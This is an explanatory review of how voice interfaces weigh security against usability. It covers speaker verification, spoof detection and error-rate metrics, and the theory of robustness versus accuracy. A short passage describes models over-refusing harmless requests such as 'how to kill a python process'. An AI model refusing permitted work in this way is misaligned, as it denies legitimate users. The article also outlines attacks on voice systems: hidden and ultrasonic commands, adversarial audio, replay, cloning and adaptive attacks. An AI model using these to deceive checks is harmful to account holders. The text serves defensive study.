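# Robustness versus usability in voice interfaces: how defences against audio attacks can refuse legitimate users

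## How voice interfaces decide what to accept, and how they are attacked

A voice interface is any system that acts on speech, from a smart speaker to a bank's phone line. Speaking leaves the hands free and needs no screen, which makes these systems convenient for most people and nearly indispensable for some. Relying on speech also makes them hard to protect, because a microphone picks up the television or a stranger at the window as well as its owner. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016), an early study of the problem, described voice as "a broadcast channel open to any attacker" able to make a sound near the device.

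Designers respond to attacks with checks, but any check can accept audio made to deceive it or refuse a legitimate user. Tightening a check against deception may therefore make the system harder for legitimate users to use. How much harder depends on the check, as does what users notice when it fails.

### One spoken command, from microphone to action

Suppose someone in a kitchen says a wake word (the phrase, such as "Alexa", that makes a device start listening for a command) and then "pay the gas bill". The system may run up to five checks before it makes the payment. The order varies, and few products run all five. A bank's phone line, for example, has no wake word, and a kitchen timer doesn't need to identify the speaker.

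The device must first notice that somebody is addressing it. Apple's account of Siri as of iOS 17 describes a chain of detectors for this step alone. A small one runs all the time on a low-power processor and discards audio that seems not to contain the wake word. Apple tunes it to let doubtful cases through, because a larger model then scores them again. On a phone, another component compares the voice with the owner's, and a last one examines the whole utterance and can override the decision to wake. When any of these fails for a legitimate user, the device usually stays silent, so the user cannot tell whether it missed the sound, took it for background chatter or took the speaker for someone else. The older system described in Apple's *Hey Siri* allows for such errors by using two cut-off scores and treating a score between them as a possible genuine call in difficult conditions.

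The check on the whole utterance is meant to filter out false alarms, but it can also reject genuine users. One of its components measures how many rival transcripts remain plausible, based on Apple's hypothesis that a real request leaves few and background noise leaves many. Speech that leaves many for some other reason, such as an unfamiliar accent, will also look like a false alarm by this measure.

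Next, a speech recogniser turns the sound into words, a process called automatic speech recognition (ASR). Carlini and colleagues divide it into four steps: the recogniser filters out frequencies outside the human voice and stretches that are too quiet, cuts the rest into frames of about 20 milliseconds and extracts the dominant frequencies from each, matches these against a trained model, and ranks the candidate texts by grammar and context. Many newer systems combine several of these steps in one neural network. A failure here produces a wrong transcript, so "pay the gas bill" might become "play the gas bill" and the smart speaker would look for a song. Such errors can happen without an attacker. When Carlini and colleagues played undisguised commands to two smartphones of the time over recorded background noise, the phones understood 85% of the commands overall, but "turn on airplane mode"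 in only 30 of 40 trials. Recognisers have improved a great deal since.

For a payment, it also matters who is speaking. Speaker verification compares a voice with a recording that the claimed person enrolled earlier. Apple's 2018 article *Personalized Hey Siri* describes one such system. The user says five phrases at set-up, and software converts each into a list of numbers that represents the voice and, ideally, not the acoustics of the room. The phone converts each new utterance in the same way, averages its similarity to all the stored examples, and wakes if the average exceeds a fixed value. It adds accepted utterances to the profile until there are 40, so the profile comes to include speech from kitchens and cars as well as from the quiet room where the owner set up the phone. If the check wrongly rejects the owner, the phone does not respond. On a bank line, the caller hears that the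 identity check has failed, and may have to repeat a phrase or answer security questions.

NIST, the US standards institute, treats such refusals as tolerable in its July 2025 digital identity guidelines because a user can often try again or authenticate another way. The guidelines still forbid voice comparison for authentication, but permit face, fingerprint and iris comparison under certain conditions. They bind US federal agencies, while private banks remain free to use voice.

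A matching voice may still come from a loudspeaker. A spoof detector is a classifier that separates genuine speech (live speech from a legitimate user) from synthetic, converted or replayed speech. A liveness check tests more narrowly whether the sound comes from a person present at the microphone. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* that loudspeakers and human vocal cords leave different acoustic traces, which a microphone array can pick up. Users probably find a wrongful rejection at this stage the most baffling kind, because their voice and words were both right and the system typically gives the same message as for a failed identity check.

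In newer assistants, a language model then decides what to do with the request. Some products give the model the recogniser's transcript, while others use a model that takes in the sound directly. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested both designs on more than 6,000 synthetic spoken requests, some of which required the model to use software tools for cab booking, food ordering or payments. The transcript-based designs did better, but even the best of them filled in the details of a tool call correctly only 60.6% of the time on average in English. So the gas bill might go unpaid, or the model might pay the wrong amount, even when no security check is involved. The model can also refuse a request, which is the right response to the 12% of the benchmark's requests that ask for something harmful.

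Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. *AOR-Bench* (2026) gives the textbook example of a model that refuses to answer "how to kill a python process", a routine programming question, because of the word "kill". Audio adds a difficulty that text lacks, because background sound can show that words that seem threatening on their own are harmless, as when an actor is rehearsing. A model that misses the background will refuse.

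Small error rates add up along this chain. If each of five checks wrongly stopped 3% of genuine commands, and the errors were independent, the system would reject about 14% of them (1 − 0.97⁵). Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a noisy room or a strong accent causes errors at several stages at once. The total would then be lower than 14%, but the same people would face more of the rejections.

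### How researchers count the errors

The usual measure for recognisers is word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser substituted, deleted or inserted as a percentage of the words spoken. If it transcribes "pay the gas bill" as "play the gas bill", it has made one substitution in four words, an error rate of 25%. Transcribing it as "pay a gas bill" gives the same rate, though that error would do the user no harm. Because the measure weighs all words equally, a recogniser can have a low error rate and still get the one important word wrong.

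The measured word error rate also depends on how the scoring software standardises text, for instance whether it counts "3" and "three" as the same word. *OpenWER* (Kuhn and Zimmermann, 2026) compared scoring software across 52 languages and found that better handling of spelling conventions and compound words lowered the measured rate by as much as 25 percentage points, with no change to the recogniser. Comparisons are most reliable when one team scores every system the same way, as *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) did for 86 systems.

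Most of the other checks produce a score, and the system accepts the input if the score is above the acceptance threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, the system accepts a caller who scores 0.74 but refuses the same caller if a bad line lowers the score to 0.66. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that the system refuses, so 30 refusals in 1,000 genuine calls is a rate of 3%. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor or crafted inputs that it accepts, so 10 acceptances in 1,000 such inputs is a rate of 1%.

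A false acceptance rate depends a good deal on who the impostors were. The standard test, which *To train or not to train adversarially* (2022) sets out, uses pairs of recordings. A genuine pair comes from one speaker, and an impostor pair comes from two different people, neither of whom is trying to imitate the other. The resulting rate measures how often a system mistakes two such people for the same speaker. NIST limits the use of biometrics partly because the rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". A device that listens all day for a wake word has no fixed number of attempts, so engineers instead count false wake-ups per hour or per month.

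Papers often summarise the two rates as the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false rejections and false acceptances are equally frequent. For example, if a threshold refuses 40 of 1,000 genuine callers and accepts 40 of 1,000 impostors, the equal error rate is 4%. In a finite test the two rates seldom match exactly, so researchers average them at the threshold where they are closest. Apple used the equal error rate to compare three versions of its speaker check, which scored 8.0%, 5.3% and 4.3%. A product can use a different threshold, however. In a separate test of the complete feature, Apple's best version refused 5.2% of its owners' calls and accepted 3.2% of other people's.

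The threshold also shifts when the test recordings change. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) reports that the equal-error threshold moved from −3.78 to 1.95 when one set of test recordings was replaced with another. An equal error rate is a fair measure of how well a system separates two particular sets of recordings, but a bank cannot use it to predict what share of its customers the system will refuse.

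"False positive" has opposite meanings in speaker verification and spoof detection, so confusing the two reverses the meaning of a result. In speaker verification, a positive is a match, so a false positive is an accepted impostor. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses the term this way. Spoof detection treats a detected fake as the positive, which makes a false positive a refused human. Kwok and colleagues follow that convention and note that earlier papers used other labels. FA means a refused human in one of those papers and an accepted fake in another.

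| What happened | Speaker verification | Spoof detection | Wake word, in Apple's usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system refused a genuine user | false negative, false rejection, false non-match | false positive | false reject, miss |
| The system accepted something it should have refused | false positive, false acceptance, false match | false negative | imposter accept (wrong person), false accept (wrong phrase) |

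*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) lists commercial detectors with false positive rates from 1.0% to 53.7%, though it is a vendor's paper about its own success and should be read with caution. The highest rate means that the detector flagged more than half of the real speech as fake, but someone used to speaker verification would think it had accepted that share of the fakes. From here on, "false rejection" means that a system refused a genuine user.

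### Five ways to deceive a voice interface

Crafted input is audio that an attacker has made or altered to produce a chosen result. There are several kinds, which target different checks.

Some voice commands are intelligible to machines but not to people. To produce such commands, Carlini and colleagues, building on earlier work by Vaidya and others, removed features of speech that listeners rely on and recognisers ignore. Phones accepted the garbled "OK Google" in 95% of trials, while only 22% of human transcribers understood it. The attack worked less well with "call 911", which phones accepted in 40% of trials and 94% of transcribers understood.

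A subtler attack is the adversarial example, audio that an attacker changes slightly, optimising it against a model so that the model errs while people hear little difference. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) dates such attacks on voice systems to the mid-2010s. They work best when the attacker has full access to the model, and often fail when the sound has to travel through a room. Wang and colleagues tried several kinds of attack on commercial assistants in 2023 and found the assistants more resistant than earlier research had suggested.

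Ultrasonic commands are too high-pitched for people to hear, but a quirk of microphone hardware can turn them into a signal that the recogniser treats as speech. DolphinAttack demonstrated the method in 2017.

Replay is the oldest and simplest method of attack, since it needs only a recording of the victim and something to play it on. According to Kamel and colleagues, researchers in the 1990s found that a recording was enough to get past early speaker verification.

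Cloned voices go further, because the attacker can make the victim appear to say anything. In a widely reported 2019 case, fraudsters imitated a German chief executive and persuaded a British energy executive to transfer €220,000. The fraud deceived a person, not a voice interface, but the same technology can be used against speaker verification. Kamel and colleagues write that an impersonation once needed hours of recorded speech, but by the early 2020s it needed only seconds. They regard cloning as the more mature threat today, since it requires no knowledge of the system under attack.

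### What genuine speech sounds like

Legitimate users do not supply clean, uniform audio either. Accents change the speech sounds that a recogniser must identify. A cold changes the user's voice, which speaker verification compares with a recording made in good health. Disfluency (repetitions, prolonged sounds and pauses) is a feature of stuttering, but everyone's speech contains some. It can break up a wake word or cause a device to register the end of speech too early. Apple wanted its speaker check to cope with a "groggy morning voice" and a raised one, but acknowledged that large echoing rooms, cars and wind remained harder. *Sok* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that distance weakens the signal and that reflections from walls and furniture blur it.

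Crafted input differs from this natural variation because an attacker designs it to exploit a model's weaknesses. The attacker can try a thousand versions of a sound, keep the one that works and, in an adaptive attack, design it with knowledge of the defence in place. A system might therefore handle almost all natural variation well and still fail on one carefully chosen input. A system could also resist every known attack but be unable to understand a user with a sore throat.

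The software cannot detect the purpose behind a sound, however. It has only a waveform and a score, and a blocked nose can lower the score just as a poor forgery can. Some legitimate users are hard to distinguish from attackers even in principle. For example, a person who cannot speak may use a communication aid that plays a synthetic voice through a loudspeaker. Limits that hamper attackers may also hamper everybody else. The phones that Carlini and colleagues tested stopped recognising speech from more than 3.5 metres away, perhaps because the designers had chosen to discard distant sound. Both attackers and owners therefore had to be within that distance.

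## What theory predicts: thresholds, rare attacks and tolerance of variation

Most of the checks described so far compare a score with an acceptance threshold, and making that threshold stricter to block more attacks also refuses more legitimate users. This part of the conflict between security and usability is uncontroversial. The rest depends on the model that produces the score, and researchers disagree about whether training it to resist crafted input makes it worse at handling ordinary speech.

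### A threshold trades one error for the other

In a hypothetical speaker check, genuine callers' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 2, and impostors' scores follow one with a mean of −2. Both have a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 0, the check refuses 2.3% of genuine callers and accepts 2.3% of impostors. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts false acceptance to 0.13% but increases false rejection to 15.9%.

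Suppose an account holder catches a cold, which lowers her mean score to 1. The check then refuses 15.9% of her calls at a threshold of 0 and 50% at a threshold of 1. If a fraudster's clone of her voice also averages 1, with the same spread, it still gets through half the time at the higher threshold.

| Threshold | Healthy owner refused | Owner with a cold refused | Ordinary impostor accepted | Clone accepted |
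|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 50% | 0.13% | 50% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 97.7% | under 0.001% | 2.3% |

The owner with a cold and the clone have the same distribution of scores, so at any threshold the check rejects the same share of attempts from each. Accepting only 2.3% of the clone's attempts would require a threshold of 3, which would also reject the healthy owner more than four times in five.

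Each threshold gives one pair of error rates, and plotting all the pairs gives a detection error trade-off curve. Choosing a point on that curve is a design decision that depends on the application, according to *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*. Changing the threshold lowers one error rate only by raising the other, so lowering both requires better evidence. For example, averaging the scores of two utterances with independent errors would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.71 and both error rates at a threshold of 0 to about 0.2%.

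Averaging more utterances doesn't help everyone, though. At a threshold of 1, the check would still refuse half of the hoarse owner's attempts, because her cold lowers the score of every utterance. If the check could detect the cold, it could lower her threshold to −0.5. It would then refuse her 6.7% of the time and accept 6.7% of ordinary impostors, but it would also accept 93% of the clone's attempts. Telling her apart from the clone takes a different kind of evidence, such as a code sent to her phone.

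### When attacks are rare

The share of flagged callers who are genuine depends on how common attacks are, as well as on the detector's error rates. A phone line might take a million calls, of which 100 are attacks. If its spoof detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls, it will raise 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones (1% of 999,900). More than 99% of the flagged calls will be genuine.

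Half of the alarms would be true if the detector flagged only about one genuine call in 10,500. About half would also be true if the detector were unchanged but 10,000 of the million calls were attacks, since it would then raise 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the line handles flagged callers. Hanging up on them would turn away 10,000 customers. Asking them a security question that 98% of genuine callers can answer would turn away about 200, although some attackers would also know the answer.

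*Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about a hypothetical bank. If the bank expects 99% of requests to come from account holders, it may lose more money by refusing some of them than it loses to fraud, even if each fraud costs far more than each refusal. But the bank can't treat the attack rate as fixed. Attackers go where they expect to succeed, so the rate may be low partly because of the detector that the bank is thinking of loosening.

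### What happens when checks are in series

Three checks with independent false rejection rates of 2%, 3% and 1% together refuse 5.9% of genuine calls (1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99), which is almost the sum of the three rates. An attacker's chances of passing each check multiply, so a clone with a 50% chance of passing the speaker check and a 5% chance of passing the spoof detector gets past both only 2.5% of the time. Designers like to add checks because each one blocks a large proportion of the remaining attacks and adds a few percentage points of refusals.

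Both calculations assume that the checks err independently. Kinnunen and colleagues make this assumption in their formulas for a spoof detector followed by a speaker check, mainly because it lets separate teams measure the two systems' error rates. They also argue that the two systems do different jobs and often come from different developers. However, they acknowledge that both systems process the same recording, which can make their errors dependent.

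At the other extreme, everyone who fails the 1% and 2% checks might also fail the 3% check, in which case the three checks together refuse only 3% of genuine calls. Suppose that 1,000 customers each call ten times. If errors are independent, about 455 customers are refused at least once, and a second attempt nearly always succeeds. If the same 3% fail every time, 30 customers can never get in, while the other 970 are never refused.

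A single retry cuts refusals from 5.9% to about 0.35% in the independent case but does not help the 30. NIST's argument that a refused user can often try again therefore holds for temporary errors, such as those caused by a burst of noise. People whose voices the system persistently misjudges need another way to authenticate, and an average false rejection rate doesn't show how many such people there are.

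### Putting a price on each error

To choose a threshold deliberately, a designer has to decide how bad each error is and how often each kind of caller turns up. The detection cost function, which NIST uses in its evaluations of speaker recognition, combines these judgements with the measured error rates:

expected cost = (cost of a false rejection × share of genuine attempts × false rejection rate) + (cost of a false acceptance × share of impostor attempts × false acceptance rate)

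The costs and shares also fix the best threshold. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, derive the rule for scores that are log-likelihood ratios. Such a score is the logarithm of how many times likelier the audio would be from the claimed speaker than from somebody else. The system should accept when the score exceeds

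log(cost of false acceptance ÷ cost of false rejection) − log(share of genuine attempts ÷ share of impostor attempts).

In the invented speaker check, the log-likelihood ratio is four times the score, so the best threshold is a quarter of this value. The table applies the rule to four sets of assumptions. The 2019 NIST settings are as reproduced in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*. The first bank uses the settings that Kinnunen and colleagues chose for their own bank, leaving out crafted input for now.

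| Assumptions | Genuine share | Cost of a false acceptance, in refusals | Best threshold | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, equal costs | 50% | 1 | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| NIST's 2019 evaluation | 5% | 1 | 0.74 | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| Bank | 99% | 10 | −0.57 | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Bank with costlier fraud | 99% | 1,000 | 0.58 | 7.8% | 0.5% |

All four rows use the same speaker check, but its false rejection rate varies twentyfold. NIST's settings suit a search for one voice among many recordings, where most comparisons involve different people. A bank that copied the resulting threshold would refuse a tenth of its customers to stop impostors, who rarely call.

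None of these rows includes crafted input. *t-DCF* (2018) added it to the sum as a third kind of attempt, with its own share and cost. The "t" stands for tandem, because the measure applies to a spoof detector and a speaker check working in series. To make results comparable, Kinnunen and colleagues divide the cost by that of a trivial alternative, which is either no spoof detector or one that refuses everybody. With the speaker check held fixed, a value of 1 means that the spoof detector is no better than this alternative.

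They tried this on entries to ASVspoof, a series of research competitions in spoof detection. When they assumed that 0.1% of attempts were attacks, the cost for one good entry from 2019 was only slightly below 1, because attacks were too rare for the detector to make much difference. They add that if there are no attacks, it is best to use no detector.

The same reasoning gives a break-even point for the phone line with a million calls. Its detector stops at most 95 break-ins and causes about 10,000 refusals, so at that setting it is worth using only if a successful attack does more than about 105 times as much harm as a refusal. If the speaker check would have stopped half of those attacks anyway, the break-even ratio doubles to about 210. The bank's ratio of ten to one is far below both. A real bank might well consider an emptied account as harmful as several hundred refusals, and the detector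 would then be worth its false alarms.

When checks run in series, a very good match at one can't make up for a narrow failure at another. Some newer systems therefore merge the evidence into a single score. The t-DCF can't evaluate these systems because it requires two scores. *a-DCF* (Shim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version for any design that produces one score. It multiplies cost, share and error rate for each of three groups (genuine users, ordinary impostors and crafted input), then adds the results.

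A system's normalised cost depends on how common attacks are assumed to be. Two sets of assumptions both make any false acceptance ten times as costly as a refusal, but crafted input is 5% of attempts in one and 1% in the other. Suppose a system refuses 5.9% of genuine users and accepts 1% of ordinary impostors and 10% of crafted attempts. Its normalised cost is 0.18 under the first set and 0.34 under the second. The cost is almost twice as high when attacks are rarer because the system's refusals give less protection.

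The assumed attack rate can also decide whether an individual call is accepted. A caller's voice might match the enrolled speaker very well, while the audio, before the attack rate is considered, is twice as likely to be cloned as live. Under the rule that Kurnaz and colleagues give for three kinds of caller, the system compares the expected loss from accepting the call with the expected loss from refusing it. If the system assumes that 5% of calls are attacks, these losses are about 1.0 and 0.94, so it refuses. If it assumes 1%, they are 0.2 and 0.98, so it accepts the same recording.

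Nobody derives the assumed attack rate from data, which is awkward because so much depends on it. Kinnunen and colleagues acknowledge that it is subjective. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR*, follow the latest ASVspoof competition in assuming 5%, 500 times the rate on the invented phone line. Their model at least lets an operator change the assumption after training, for instance to tighten the system during a wave of fraud and relax it afterwards.

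Published costs are also usually minimums, which researchers find by choosing the best threshold after seeing the correct answers. A product's designer has to set the threshold beforehand. When Kinnunen and colleagues set a spoof detector's threshold on one batch of synthetic and converted speech and tested it on another with different attacks, one leading entry's cost rose from 0.037 to 0.326. For replayed speech, where a single simulation had produced all the attacks, the cost of a leading entry hardly changed. The formula for the best threshold therefore depends on how well the designer knows what attacks to expect.

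Even the minimums leave room for improvement. Kurnaz and colleagues' best system reached 0.196 on the latest ASVspoof data, about a fifth of the trivial alternative's score. They trained it to minimise the a-DCF directly, a method that *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) introduced to target a chosen balance between convenience and security.

### The case for a trade-off inside the model

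Developers usually harden a model against adversarial examples with adversarial training. They repeatedly search for the small change to each training example that most increases the model's error, then train the model on the changed version. Image classifiers trained this way often become less accurate on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that this loss may be unavoidable for some tasks, and proved it for a task they constructed.

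Their imaginary classifier sorts inputs into two classes using one strong clue and many faint ones. The strong clue takes the value +1 or −1 and points to the right class 95% of the time. Each faint clue is random noise shifted slightly towards the right class. With 10,000 faint clues, each shifted by 0.03 standard deviations, their average gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, so a classifier built for high accuracy should rely on them.

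An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 makes all the faint ones lean towards the wrong answer, and a classifier that relies on their average is then right about 0.1% of the time. The shift is too small to reverse the strong clue, so a classifier that uses only that clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No classifier can do much better on both counts. On unaltered inputs, the strong clue contradicts the faint ones about 5% of the time. To be right more than 95% of the time, a classifier has to follow the faint clues in some of those cases, and to reach 99% it has to do so in about four-fifths of them. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look like those cases, so following the faint clues now gives the wrong answer. Since 95% is 19 times 5%, accuracy under attack can be at most 19 times the error rate on unaltered inputs. A classifier that is 99% accurate on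 unaltered inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the task.

However, Tsipras and colleagues built this limit into their example by choosing a task for which no classifier is both very accurate and very robust, and an attacker just strong enough to reverse the faint clues. Whether real tasks resemble it is an empirical question, and their own image experiments gave mixed results. With full training sets, accuracy on unaltered images fell as the training attacks grew stronger, but adversarial training improved that accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits.

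*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes the conflict in terms of shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in the training environment but fail elsewhere. Training a model to rely less on them often lowers its accuracy on data like the training data. The paper proposes relying on features that cause the right answer rather than ones that merely accompany it, but for most tasks those causal features still have to be identified. If shortcuts explain the conflict, a recogniser that stops relying on the habits of its most typical speakers might do slightly worse for them and better for everyone else.

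In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) identified a different danger. Besides being so sensitive that it changes its answer when the meaning hasn't changed, a model can be so tolerant that it keeps the same answer when the meaning has. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly tolerant model still reads it as a 3.

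Adversarial training needs a definition of a small change, usually a limit on some numerical distance between two inputs. If that distance doesn't match human judgement, any limit will be wrong for some inputs. A low limit leaves the model sensitive to changes that people would ignore, and a high limit makes it insensitive to changes that matter to them. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the original task, because a model could then classify any input by finding its nearest labelled example.

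They tested the idea on handwritten digits, with 40 people judging the altered images. One model was mathematically proven to classify at least 87% of test images correctly even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). When the researchers altered 50 images by hand within that limit, the model agreed with the human judges only 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it counted the original labels as correct, and people now saw different digits. Every robust model they tried did worse on these images than an undefended one. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

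### The reply: classes that are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the trade-off is not inherent. They call classes "r-separated" if members of different classes are always at least 2r apart. A classifier can then assign each input to the class with the nearest member. An attacker who moves an input by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so the classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to that distance.

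They then measured four collections of images, and the condition held except for a few duplicates and very noisy examples. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the closest pair of training images with different labels was 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the size of the usual attack. The hypothetical task of Tsipras and colleagues fails the condition because bell curves extend indefinitely, so the two classes overlap.

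Existing training methods nevertheless lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, while the most robust method compared gave 84.5% and 48.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute this loss to the methods, which fit their training images much better than new ones. On photographs of house numbers, adding dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised one method's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% on unaltered images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack.

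The theorem in this reply shows that a good classifier exists, but it is less useful as a guide to building one. The classifier in the proof requires the distance to every possible member of each class, which no training method supplies. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that models may rely on fragile clues even where a robust and accurate classifier exists.

The measured distances may also overstate how much variation a classifier can safely tolerate. Yang and colleagues found that handwritten digits with different labels were at least 0.737 apart, which implies a safe tolerance of up to about 0.37. But when Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand by no more than 0.3 per pixel, people read a different digit in about a quarter of cases. A classifier with a tolerance of 0.37 would get those wrong. The classes looked well separated because the collection happened to contain few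 borderline digits. Yang and colleagues warn that curated benchmarks can give "a false sense of security".

### From images to speech

All of these experiments used images, and how far the arguments carry over depends on what the voice interface is trying to decide.

In spoof detection, the weakest assumption is that the two classes are separated. Cats and dogs look different, but a cloned voice need differ from genuine speech only in its origin, and the distance between the classes shrinks as the people who make clones remove audible differences. A perfect recording played through a perfect loudspeaker would be identical to the live voice, so no detector could accept one and refuse the other from the sound alone. Yang and colleagues' theorem doesn't help in that case, and the system again can't accept a hoarse owner without the risk of accepting her clone. The human judges that Tramèr and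 colleagues relied on would be of little use either, because they couldn't hear which voice was genuine.

Speaker verification is a less clear case. Two people saying the same phrase rarely produce nearly identical waveforms, if only because their timing differs, so their recordings may well be r-separated for small attacks. The classifier could still be hard to learn, because it would have to allow for every way the owner might speak, including ways she hasn't yet recorded. A speaker check could plausibly reach high accuracy by combining many small features of a voice, like the faint clues in Tsipras and colleagues' model, but the theorem doesn't show how much real checks depend on such features.

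People agree on what was said most of the time, so a speech recogniser could in principle be both robust and accurate. But it is hard to define what counts as a small change to the audio. Noise from a passing lorry alters the waveform a great deal without changing the words, whereas the difference between "fifteen" and "fifty" takes up only a fraction of a second. A limit on waveform distance large enough to allow for the lorry would therefore also allow the number to change. Tramèr and colleagues describe this mismatch.

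Ordinary noise differs from an attack because nobody has chosen it to do the most harm. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) uses simple examples to show that accuracy on clean inputs can be a misleading guide to accuracy under such noise. If noise changes a model's answers more than half the time, improving its clean accuracy makes it worse on noisy inputs, because the noise then turns more right answers into wrong ones. A recogniser that excels on studio recordings may therefore be a poor choice for a noisy kitchen.

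The theory also treats accuracy as a single number. Yang and colleagues point out that an overall score may hide errors on a very small class. In a voice interface, that class could be speakers with an uncommon accent. Adversarial training might considerably raise a recogniser's word error rate for these speakers while leaving its average rate unchanged.

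## Experiments on speech recognisers: what defences cost in recognising ordinary speech

Researchers can measure how many extra errors a defence causes for legitimate users by running the same recordings through a speech recogniser with and without the defence and comparing the word error rates. They also need to test it against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence, because a defence that fails this test leaves users with extra errors and little protection.

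These experiments make little use of adversarial training, the method at the centre of the theoretical dispute. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, point out that the strong attacks needed for this training take much longer to compute for speech recognition than for classification. Most defences for recognisers instead alter the sound before recognition or look for signs of an attack in the output.

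Many of the recognisers in these tests date from 2016 to 2024 and make more mistakes than current ones. The difference in error rate between the defended and undefended versions of a recogniser is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

### Prompts, puzzles and degraded sound

Carlini and colleagues proposed several defences against their 2016 hidden voice commands, which phones often understood but many people did not. The least intrusive is a beep, vibration or flashing light whenever the device accepts a command. This never makes the device refuse anyone, but it helps only if the owner is nearby, notices the signal and can still undo the action. People also tend to ignore warnings they get all day.

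Asking the user to confirm each command aloud gives more protection but makes every request longer. A fixed reply such as "yes" would be useless, since an attacker could hide that word in the same way. Carlini and colleagues therefore considered audio CAPTCHAs, distorted recordings of digits or letters that people should be able to transcribe but computers should not. They cut up 50 challenges from each of two services and fed them to Google's speech recogniser, which perfectly transcribed more than two-thirds of one set and more than half of the other.

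They noted that people find these puzzles hard, and that one of the services accepted nearly correct answers for that reason, but they did not measure how long users took or how often they failed. As recognisers improve, puzzles that still defeat them will probably defeat more people too.

The harm to ordinary speech recognition was easier to measure for another defence, a filter that deliberately lowers sound quality. It randomly discards some of the samples that make up a digital recording. Ordinary speech can lose some quality and still be recognised, but a hidden command is already barely intelligible to the recogniser and may stop working. Carlini and colleagues tested the filter on 16,440 normal commands and 27,589 hidden ones.

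| Share of samples kept | Hidden commands recognised | Accuracy lost on normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 41.74% | none |
| 92% | 26.60% | 1.06 points |
| 80% | 7.49% | 14.35 points |

The 92% filter blocked 15 of every 100 hidden commands and lost about one of every 100 normal ones. Tightening it to 80% blocked another 19 hidden commands per hundred but lost another 13 normal ones. Carlini and colleagues thought people who depend on voice control would probably find the larger loss unacceptable. But the 92% filter still let through almost two-thirds of the hidden commands that had worked without it, and an attacker can repeat a command that fails.

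A classifier trained to tell hidden commands from normal ones did much better. With recorded background noise added to both kinds, it caught 99.8% of the hidden commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of the normal ones. It also wrongly rejected 0.8% of 569 recordings of people with different regional accents. That rate is four times as high, but it represents about five recordings, too few to show whether particular accents were at a disadvantage.

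The classifier caught only 69.3% of a stronger type of hidden command, which the researchers had made with full knowledge of the recogniser and left out of the training data. They did not test commands designed to evade the filter or the classifier, and acknowledged that an attacker might be able to make them.

### Removing sound that people cannot hear

Recognisers make use of sounds that people cannot hear, and an attacker can hide changes among them. *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) describes two filters meant to prevent this. One removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which contribute little to speech. The other removes sounds too faint for a listener to notice. This threshold changes from moment to moment, because a loud tone masks quieter sounds that are close to it in pitch or time.

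A setting in decibels controls how much the second filter removes. At 0 dB the filter removes only sounds an average listener could not hear, and at 14 dB it also removes sounds up to 14 dB above that limit. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained a new version of Kaldi, a widely used open-source recogniser, for each setting. They measured each version's word error rate on 333 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, read aloud.

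The undefended recogniser had a word error rate of 5.90%. The frequency limits alone lowered it to 5.55%, which suggests that the discarded frequencies had not been helping. Adding the second filter at 0 dB gave 6.10%. The tightest setting gave 7.83%, about two more errors per hundred words than the undefended recogniser made, an increase of about a third.

The adaptive attacker knew every detail of the system and calculated each adversarial example through both filters to avoid wasting effort on sounds they would remove. The attacker tried to make the recogniser transcribe 50 recordings as "send secret financial report". The attack succeeded on all 50 at 0 dB, 46 at 6 dB, 27 at 9 dB, two at 12 dB and none at 14 dB. Eisenhofer and colleagues caution that it might still have worked on other recordings.

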